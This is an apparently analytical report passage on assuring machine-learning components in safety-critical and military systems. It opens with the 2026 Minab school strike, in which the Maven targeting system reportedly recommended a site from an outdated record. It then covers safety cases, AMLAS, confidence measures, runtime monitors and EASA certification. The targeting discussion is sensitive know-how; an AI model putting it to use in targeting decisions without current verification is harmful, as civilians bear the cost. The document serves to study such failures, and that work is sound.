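On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Press reports said about 120 children were killed, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016.

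In September, US press reports gave more detail. Phoenix, a Chinese news site, summarises one of them in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, and some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's review also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

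How much the software contributed is still in dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who blame the people who built and checked the target list. They think the site was probably on a list compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. But EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have left a false record in the database, Maven may have presented it as a target, and staff may have assumed the software would have caught any problem.

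If staff did assume this, they made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission, so the cadets' good results don't show whether they would also avoid errors of omission.

A confidence score could not have revealed by itself that the record was out of date. Suppose a recogniser compares a satellite image with the record of a naval building and gives a 0.98 probability that they show the same building. That score may be perfectly calibrated, because the walls are where the record puts them. The decision to strike depends on a different probability:

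$$P(\text{building still in military use}) = P(\text{match}) \times P(\text{use unchanged} \mid \text{match})$$

If 1% of listed buildings change use each year, about 90.4% are unchanged after ten years. Multiplying that share by the model's score of 0.98 gives about 0.89, but the score itself stays at 0.98. The model calculates its score from its inputs, so if a building produces the same inputs as a barracks and as a school, it gets the same score. Tests may also miss the error, because if engineers take the "correct" labels from the same database, a match with an outdated record counts as a success.

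Different inputs could have exposed the change. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and an internet search would have found the school. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers could ask for a computer comparison of old and new images but would normally do so after noticing an anomaly. The check best suited to finding the change therefore depended on someone having already seen a sign of it. A simple rule based on the age of the record would avoid this. It could block any strike on a site that nobody had checked against recent images within, say, the past month, regardless of the score.

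Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they use sources that the original record did not. They could also give staff another system whose lack of warnings they take as reassurance.

### What incident reports leave out

An incident report can show that a particular chain of failures is possible, and sometimes which safeguard would have broken it, but it cannot give a failure rate. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month. Without a full count of the mistaken strikes, nobody can say whether Maven made them more or less common. A strike on a school full of children attracts reporters, but a strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a depot may never come to light. Newspapers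 also do not report the occasions when an operator spotted bad advice and rejected it.

Secrecy makes the selection worse. The Pentagon began investigating the Minab strike in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported calls to publish the findings in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The findings were still unpublished in late October. Until they are released, the public account depends largely on unnamed officials and a company defending its product, all of whom may have reasons to shift the blame.

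Early accounts can also be wrong about which part of a system was at fault. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations. They consider early reports "likely incorrect" in claiming that operators had only seconds to decide, and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If a commander sets the confidence threshold too low, operators who follow it exactly will approve bad targets even if they have no automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical will not correct the threshold.

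A force could learn more from its logs if it kept them for every case, not only for disasters. For each recommendation, it would need to record the confidence score, the date of the underlying record, the operator's first answer, the time taken, the final decision and what later turned out to be true. An authority could then see how often operators are right on the cases the system refers to them, and whether they still check its advice when the pace rises.

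## How a safety case combines the evidence

Before a force approves a system, it must weigh its logs of every recommendation together with flight trials, calibration tests and monitor records. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that detailed safety rules soon went out of date and encouraged people to comply without thinking. Under the safety-case approach, the organisation that creates a risk must explain why its controls are sufficient.

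### Claims and evidence

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The tree starts with a top claim, which a stated strategy divides into sub-claims until each rests on evidence. A small tree for the refuelling network might look like this:

- Errors by the network do not make the boom's path unsafe in clear and cloudy skies over sea and desert.
  - The network misplaces the receiver in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. (Evidence: 2,995 clean approaches.)
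  - If it does misplace the receiver, the monitor stops the boom in time. (Evidence: tests with deliberately damaged networks.)
  - Operators who take over decide correctly. (Evidence: logs of past referrals.)

Engineers also attach assumptions to the claims, for example that the test flights resemble flights in service. If the squadron starts refuelling over snow, this assumption fails and the 2,995 clean approaches no longer support the first sub-claim.

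### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such an argument about a learned component. It has six stages, each with a template argument for engineers to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. AMLAS requires targets for performance and robustness but does not prescribe measures of uncertainty. The last column of the table suggests where such measures would fit for the refuelling network.

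| Stage | What engineers must argue | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements suit the system and its surroundings | Tolerable failure rate, range of operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model capture the safety requirements | Required accuracy of outputs scored near the decision thresholds |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Number of images per condition, labelling errors, a separate calibration set |
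| 4. Learning | The type of model and its training are suitable | Reasons for choosing, say, an ensemble over a single network |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data its developers have not used | Failure-rate bounds, calibration results, risk-coverage curve |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its targets in the real system | Scores rechecked on the aircraft's computer, runtime monitoring |

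The stop-sign example shows how a safety requirement can lose some of its meaning between stages. In stage 1, the detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. If engineers count all frames together, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears would pass. In stage 2, the requirement becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its bounding boxes fit the signs. It depends on the order of the confidence scores but not on their values, so an overconfident detector can also pass. A boom controller that acts on scores above 0.98 needs a separate requirement for calibration.

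In stage 3, the engineers find that their images come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain, and that few show heavy rain. They remove the irrelevant signs and add synthetic rain. For stage 5, they collect difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. These are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them does not predict the failure rate in service. For the same reason, conformal prediction calibrated on them would not give the promised coverage on ordinary roads. In stage 6, the engineers repeat the tests on the car's computer because it stores the network's weights less precisely than the development computer did.

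Experience with a system in service can lead engineers to reconsider their original hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and its discovery led the developers to revisit their analysis.

Engineers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian braking system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that systems assured with it fail less often. Paterson and colleagues say it is still unclear how to define precise safety metrics or justify the criteria for data. AMLAS also assumes that a wider safety analysis has already set the right requirements for the component.

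### A naval framework

*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) applies AMLAS to machine learning for naval cameras and similar sensors. Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, presented the framework at a defence conference in April 2026. The framework covers hazards from malfunctions and from using a working system in unsuitable conditions. It also includes health monitoring, watchdogs (timers that react when software stops responding) and designs that tolerate faults.

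Assurance becomes stricter as systems move from needing a person's approval for each action to needing only supervision. Suppose a ship's detector is wrong in 1 of 100 alerts and an operator who checks each alert catches 90% of the errors. One alert in 1,000 then leads to a wrong action. If the operator only supervises and catches half the errors, the detector can be wrong in at most 1 of 500 alerts to keep the same rate of wrong actions. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit takes about 1,500 error-free alerts, compared with about 300 for a limit of 1 in 100. Murali's published outline contains no test results, so it shows how a naval supplier intends to use AMLAS but not whether the framework works.

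### Uncertainty about the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term assurance uncertainty for a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. It can appear as an assurance gap, the difference between the actual failure rate in service and the estimated one:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i p(i)\,f(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(j)$$

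Here $f$ is 1 for an input on which the system fails and 0 otherwise, and $p(i)$ is how often input $i$ occurs in service. The estimate gives all $n$ test inputs equal weight. For the network tested equally over sea and desert but used mostly over desert, the gap was 8.2% − 5% = 3.2 percentage points. Engineers could calculate this gap because they knew how often the squadron flew over each, but usually nobody knows $p(i)$ for every situation that matters.

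Burton and Herd adapt a scale with four levels of uncertainty, which would apply to the refuelling network as follows:

1. The world is partly random. A gust may swing the boom across the picture.
2. The statistics are limited. A test of 1,000 images leaves a range of possible failure rates.
3. The evidence may be incomplete or unsuitable. The 1,000 images may include none with glare.
4. Engineers may not understand what causes failures. Some condition that nobody has listed may matter more than glare.

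More images of the same kind narrow that range but do not help with missing conditions or unknown causes. Burton and Herd would have high confidence in an argument only if the uncertainty were mild at all four levels.

Engineers who rely on an out-of-distribution detector assume that unfamiliar inputs will occur and cause errors, that their tests show the detector can find such inputs, and that finding them will reduce the system's failure rate. Each assumption needs its own evidence. The tests are hard to justify because unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define, and an error on an unfamiliar image may have a cause other than its unfamiliarity.

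Burton and Herd's remedies include restricting where the system operates and simplifying its task. For example, a car could brake for any obstacle without recognising pedestrians. The refuelling network might likewise locate the receiver without identifying its type. If evidence from service contradicts the argument, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until engineers can make a new case.

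### Searching for reasons to reject the case

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they may overlook evidence against it. To counter this bias, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that, wherever possible, the sub-claims in each step should together guarantee the claim above them. Engineers must then state hidden premises as "side claims" and support them too. For example, a case for a targeting system might argue that a building is a military target because it matches the one on the target list. That step needs a side claim that the building's record is still accurate, and the record for the school in Minab was not.

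Evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a good refuelling network fails once in 10,000 approaches and a bad one once in 100. The good network has a 97% chance of completing 300 approaches without a failure and the bad one a 5% chance, so a clean run has a weight of 0.90. But if the bad network is as good as the other except in glare, and no test took place in glare, the weight is zero. In most cases, they prefer ratings such as low, medium and high to exact numbers.

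A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two types. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, for example if the test images came from a poor simulator. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded near-collision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its developers have refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also proposes a way to prioritise defeaters, since new threats can emerge after deployment. For a target recogniser, a new decoy would be such a threat.

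Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team could build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed. This is a more demanding version of Dstl's advice to look for evidence against the system, and would suit military systems because an opponent will look for the same weaknesses.

### Bayesian networks and assurance measures

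Some researchers also quantify confidence in the whole argument. One approach represents the claims and evidence as a Bayesian network, which can account for pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Suppose each of two test campaigns has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are misleading. But if half of each 10% comes from errors in labels that both campaigns use, the chance rises to about 5.3%. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, usually from judgement.

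In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai model the system instead of the safety argument. Their assurance measure is the probability that a system has a required property, such as a taxiing aircraft being within 2 metres of the centreline. Their Bayesian network combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, and the output of an out-of-distribution detector. It also predicts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being 2 metres or more off the line is at least 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds. The system uses the measure to choose a command to continue, slow down or stop.

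In a flight simulator, the researchers took a neural network trained in clear weather and tested it under an overcast sky. When the aircraft was outside the limit, the network's own estimates showed this in only 1% of cases. The Bayesian network detected 99% of these cases, but raised false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. In a clear-weather test, the Bayesian network detected 80% of the cases outside the limit, and the neural network detected 20%.

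The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement. Under the boom controller's rule for weighing errors, it implies that a needless intervention is 43% as bad as continuing outside the limit. That ratio may be reasonable for a warning line well inside the runway's edge, but not for the edge itself.

### A worked example in subjective logic

Suppose the refuelling network has completed 98 approaches without a failure. With 98 supporting observations, none against and a prior weight of 2, subjective logic gives these values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

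$$b = \frac{98}{98+0+2} = 0.98, \quad d = \frac{0}{100} = 0, \quad u = \frac{2}{100} = 0.02.$$

If engineers initially consider success and failure equally likely, they add half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives a probability of 0.99 that the next approach succeeds. That figure is not the confidence that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, because a network that fails once in 100 approaches still has a 37% chance of completing 98 without a failure.

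*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how to carry such values up the tree. For each step, an assessor must judge how likely the claim is to be true if the evidence holds, and how likely if it does not. Suppose these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and the evidence holds with probability 0.99. The claim's probability is then 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.892. Even unlimited test flights could not raise it above 0.90, because the remaining doubt is about whether the tests resemble conditions in service.

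When two sources support the same claim, the calculation depends on whether they are independent. If each reports a separate set of 98 clean approaches, combining them raises belief from 0.98 to 0.99 and halves the uncertainty to 0.01. If both report the same 98 approaches, belief should stay at 0.98, because adding the counts would create false confidence.

### Updating confidence during operation

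Herd, Heinemann, Kelly and Zacchi published a method in 2026 that continues this calculation while the system is running. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the argument. In the test case, a car's detector looks for traffic cones at simulated motorway roadworks. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method adds the new results to the earlier evidence. If there were violations, it also moves some belief directly to disbelief, so confidence falls faster than it would from adding the results alone.

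In one scenario, belief dropped after violations and then slowly recovered. In a scenario without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time scenario because it supplied little evidence. These results show that the calculation responds as intended, but they do not show that low confidence predicts accidents.

The refuelling example shows how an update could trigger a no-go. Suppose that five of the ten frames after the 98 successes are violations, and that frames and approaches count equally for simplicity. Counting alone would lower belief in the claim from 0.98 to 0.94. In the new ten-frame window, belief in a violation is 5/12, or 0.42. If the penalty moves 42% of the belief in the claim to disbelief, belief falls from 0.94 to 0.55 and disbelief rises to 0.44. A rule that suspends automatic refuelling when disbelief exceeds 0.20 would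 then hand control to the operator.

Under the same assumption, belief would return to 0.90 after 39 clean windows, which at 25 frames a second is only 16 seconds of nearly identical pictures. The method treats the windows as independent, an assumption its developers plan to relax. They also suggest reacting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, to avoid repeated switching. For refuelling, it would be safer to hand over as soon as confidence drops and require sustained evidence, or a review, before the network may resume.

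In the test, the simulator also provided the true position of every cone, which would not be available in real operations. A tanker or drone would need a substitute, such as disagreement between sensors or the number of low-confidence outputs. Counting low-confidence outputs would not reveal a decoy that the recogniser classifies as a tank with high confidence.

### Criticism of the numbers, and replies

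Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that nine gave implausible results in some cases. Of the other three, two had no worked example to check and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose. Some methods hid missing or contrary evidence, and some gave results that depended on how engineers had divided up the hazards.

A simple average of confidence across hazards can hide a dangerous gap, and it also depends on how engineers divide the hazards. Suppose a system has 21 hazards, with 0.99 confidence that each of the first 20 is controlled and no evidence about the last. If the last hazard counts as zero, the average is 0.94, which looks reassuring even though that hazard could kill someone. If engineers split each of the other 20 into two, each with a confidence of 0.99, the average rises to 0.97 without any change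 to the system.

Multiplying the values exposes the missing evidence but has the opposite problem, because splitting hazards lowers the result. In subjective logic, a claim with no evidence starts at 0.5. With 0.99 for each of the other 20 hazards, the product is about 0.41. Splitting each of those 20 in two, with 0.99 for each part, reduces it to about 0.33.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any proposal works. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed example arguments. Their judgements differed from the method's results about as much as from their own earlier answers, but the researchers had set up and tested the method on the same data. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding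 whether to field a critical system.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) respond with a new method that they say is not vulnerable to these counterexamples. They no longer recommend multiplying confidence values for general use, because the result is always low for a large argument. For example, multiplying the values for 20 independent claims at 99% gives 82%. The new calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Suppose two independent methods check for the same problem and deserve 95% and 90% confidence. Their doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if confidence that the methods are independent and sufficient is only 90%, the result drops to just under 90%.

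For separate hazards, the method takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. Splitting a hazard also splits its weight, so the total stays the same. Before calculating anything, assessors must check that every claim has adequate support and that no defeater remains. They would therefore reject a case that lacks evidence for one of its hazards, a gap the average alone could hide.

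This is a good answer to the problem of missing evidence, but the weights and probabilities still depend on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the number as an addition to the logical assessment. They argue that words can mislead too, since officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that, before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low.

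Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not prove that calculation is worse than unaided judgement. Testing that would require controlled experiments or studies of past systems. Until someone does that work, an authority should not treat a safety case's 95% score as a reason to approve a recogniser. It can still use the calculation to find the doubts that affect the result most, and ask the developers for evidence on those first.

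## Certification in civil aviation

Civil aviation authorities are deciding what evidence to require before a learned component may fly. EASA has written general guidance first and expects applicants to follow it, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles individual cases first and plans to rely on general standards later. For now, both exclude components that keep learning in service. They want to start with uses where a failure would do limited harm. Military developers have begun to borrow the European process.

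### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which extends development assurance to components that learn from data. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, performs well on new data and withstands disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. For a learned component, EASA uses a W, or two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers turn requirements into datasets and a trained network, which they test on development computers. In the second, they convert the network for the aircraft's computer and test it again there. The conventional parts of the system follow an ordinary V in parallel.

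| Step | What developers do | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Work out what the system needs from the component | Safety, performance and monitoring requirements; operational design domain; data quality requirements |
| Data management | Collect, label, clean and divide the data | Separate training, validation and test sets, traceable to their sources |
| Model design | Choose the type of network, training method and measures of success | Documented design, acceptable error levels, bounds on generalisation |
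| Training and validation | Train candidate networks and compare them on the validation set | A trained network, training records, evidence that training is repeatable |
| Verification | Test the chosen network on the test set | Measured performance, stability and robustness; a check of the bounds; a final description of the network |
| Implementation | Convert the network into software or hardware for the aircraft | A running version, with evidence that conversion preserved its behaviour |
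| Integration | Test it with the aircraft's computer, sensors and other systems | Test results for every requirement |
| Completeness check | Look for gaps in the earlier work | Evidence that data and tests cover the whole operational design domain |

Developers repeat parts of the W many times, because they return to an earlier step when a later one gives a poor result. In the table, validation means comparing candidate networks. Aviation engineers also use the word for checking that requirements are correct and complete. EASA expects developers to make this check before they rely on the requirements to manage data.

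### Operating conditions and data

EASA distinguishes between the operational domain of the whole system and the operational design domain of the learned component. A tanker's operational domain might include refuelling in fog with a person steering the boom, while the network's operational design domain excludes fog. The component's domain also needs parameters such as the camera's contrast and blur from vibration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system, so the same term can describe different things in two safety cases.

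Experts have to review the list of parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another, and may forget a condition that matters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a cross-check by deriving the domain from data and measuring how far it differs from an independently specified one. A mismatch could reveal a condition missing from the experts' list or from the data, but agreement would not rule out one missing from both.

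At the requirements stage, developers must also specify how the system will check that it is still within the operational design domain, track its performance, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data. The records help developers check safety in service and investigators examine accidents. Like AMLAS, the W-shaped process sets no target for calibration, so developers have to add one if their system acts on confidence scores.

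The datasets must be complete and representative. A complete dataset covers the whole domain, while a representative one contains each condition about as often as it occurs in service. A dataset split evenly between images of sea and desert might be complete, but it would not be representative for a squadron that flies mostly over desert.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle for domains with many parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million, so even a million images would leave nearly 90% of them empty.

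To measure performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is much easier than covering every combination of all the parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, or 1,125 in all. A single image covers 45 of them. But a test set can cover every pair and still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a calm sea and a receiver in a steep turn.

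Counting boxes also misses anything the parameters leave out. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image. One method it describes estimates the probability that a whole dataset comes from the intended domain. This resembles out-of-distribution detection, so it may also miss differences that its features do not capture, a weakness Li and colleagues found in such detectors. EASA expects that assessing completeness will need several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

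For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this rule would let developers train on one video frame and test on the next, recorded a twenty-fifth of a second later, so the test would measure little more than what the model had memorised. An authority should ask developers to divide the data by flight, so that all frames from a flight go into the same set. EASA also prefers test data from real operations, with synthetic data to fill gaps such as conditions at the limits of what the aircraft can do.

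### Bounds on generalisation

EASA wants a number for how much worse a network might perform in service than in development. Developers must state this bound when they design the model and check it later on the test set. A classic formula from statistical learning theory limits the gap $G$ between the error rate on training data and the error rate on new data from the same distribution:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

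Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible set of yes-or-no labels.

If $d$ is 10,000, which would be small for an image recogniser, and developers train on 100,000 independent images, the bound is 0.55 with $\delta$ at 5%. This bound allows a network with no errors on its training images to be wrong on up to 55% of new ones. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

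In the meantime, EASA accepts bounds from the test set, which do not depend on how complex the network is. If the developers have not used the test images to choose or adjust the network, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $G$ is now the gap between the error rate on the test set and the error rate on new data, and $n$ is the number of test images. About 15,000 independent images bring this gap down to one percentage point at 95% confidence. That is achievable, but one percentage point is still ten times the failure rate in a requirement of 1 in 1,000. For such a requirement, a clean run of 2,995 trials is stronger evidence.

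Both formulas assume that the images are independent and come from an unchanged distribution, so they have the same limits as other test statistics. EASA also warns that developers who fail the test and retrain may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the network.

### Testing the network and putting it on the aircraft

An average error rate gives little information about how a network reacts to small changes, so EASA asks for separate evidence of stability. Developers change some training images or start training from different random weights, then compare the results. If five networks trained this way score equally well but fail on different scenes, each one's test score depends partly on chance. Developers also add expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, to the trained network's inputs and check how its outputs change.

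Robustness tests cover harsher conditions, including snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause mistakes. EASA considers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, a promising way to show robustness. So far they work only locally. A proof might show that no slight change to one image can move the box by more than five pixels, but it would not cover other images.

The network installed on the aircraft differs slightly from the one that passes these tests. Developers may store its weights less precisely, or remove some of them, to fit the aircraft's computer. EASA requires them to assess any effect on behaviour and to set in advance how far the outputs of the two versions may differ. For the refuelling network, that tolerance would have to cover scores as well as boxes. If the controller acts automatically only on scores above 0.98, a drop from 0.981 to 0.979 leads to a referral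 instead, even though the box has not moved.

Graphics processors, which run most neural networks on the ground, can create another problem. EASA's existing hardware guidance does not cover their special features, and tasks on these chips can interfere with one another in complex ways, which makes the tasks' timing hard to predict. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, certification is expected to require predictability, traceability and verifiable evidence that translating a network for the chip preserves the network's meaning.

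After a change, developers can reuse some of this evidence. If the tanker gets a new onboard computer, they can keep the training evidence but must repeat the steps from implementation onwards. To use the same network over snow, they need new images and must repeat the tests both before and after conversion. If they retrain the network to recognise a third type of aircraft, they must meet nearly every objective again. The completeness check applies after every change. A force that wanted to update a recogniser within a week would therefore need to automate much of the work.

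### From European guidance to European rules

The process comes from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance with no legal force of its own, but EASA can apply it to a project through special conditions. EASA was already using the earlier concept papers this way by the time of its 2023 roadmap.

EASA also classifies applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1 it assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2 it can also select and carry out actions, overseen by a person who can override it. At Level 3 it acts with a person supervising remotely or with nobody involved. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E. A target recogniser that advises a drone operator would be at Level 1, and a network that guides an automatic boom while an operator oversees it would be at Level 2.

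Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA will initially accept learned components only up to development assurance level C, or level D if they learned from unlabelled data. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some objectives at the higher assurance levels.

Issue 2 also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of a learned part within a larger system. With conventional equipment, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one part because an independent part backs it up. Under Issue 2, the developers of a neural flight controller whose function requires level B could not reduce the controller to level C by adding a runtime monitor. This rule is cautious, but the benefit of a monitor is hard to measure when the same cause can make both the controller and the monitor fail.

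EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and provides for those requirements to be included in aviation law. EASA's rulemaking is based on Issue 2 and consists of a general framework, ways to comply with it, and changes to the rules for each area of aviation.

EASA published the general framework for consultation on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework in the rules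 for each part of aviation. A September paper by EASA (2026) for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports the association's view that an AI label does not justify less control or understanding. If regulators applied this strictly, they would have to reject the refuelling network, because nobody can explain what each of its weights does. EASA is less strict and wants developers to explain the network as far as practicable and reduce the remaining risk by other means. That seems more workable, provided there is also evidence that the other means, such as a monitor, work.

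EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA, the new issue adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. At least some of the older requirements remain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* matches the Issue 2 objectives on validating requirements and verifying data with their new identifiers in Proposed Issue 03.

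EASA's September paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether their evidence covers abnormal as well as normal conditions. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which is consistent with the experiments in which people abandoned correct answers after bad advice.

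### The joint standard, still in draft

EASA's objectives describe what developers must show but often leave open how to show it. For conventional software, developers follow DO-178C, a joint industry standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration accept. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (US) set up a joint committee to write the equivalent for machine learning, which will be called both ED-324 and ARP6983.

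According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment and then leave unchanged. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C. Developers must first analyse the effects of the function failing, and cannot use the standard if those effects call for a higher level. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, although deliberate attacks and operators' mistakes are two of the main reasons why good test results may not carry over to service.

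The draft standard follows the same W-shaped process, and existing standards apply once developers turn the network into conventional software or hardware. For air traffic control, the draft covers software up to assurance level 2, whereas EASA's Issue 2 is initially limited to level 3 and less strict levels (lower numbers mean greater rigour). A supplier could therefore follow the standard and still have a product that EASA would not yet accept.

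The committee's August 2025 presentation states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepted error levels. A recogniser that is wrong once in 1,000 images is "correct" in this sense if its requirement allows two errors in 1,000, even though any particular output may be wrong.

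The standard is not yet out. A first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December. EUROCAE plans reports on human factors and information security for the same target date. It expects supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without its examples.

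The delay affects the European rules too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might not arrive in time to support its rulemaking. For EASA to recognise it, the standard must continue to serve both aircraft and air traffic control, cover the whole development of a learned component, and reflect practice across a wide range of industry.

### The American route and the Collins cruise-level adviser

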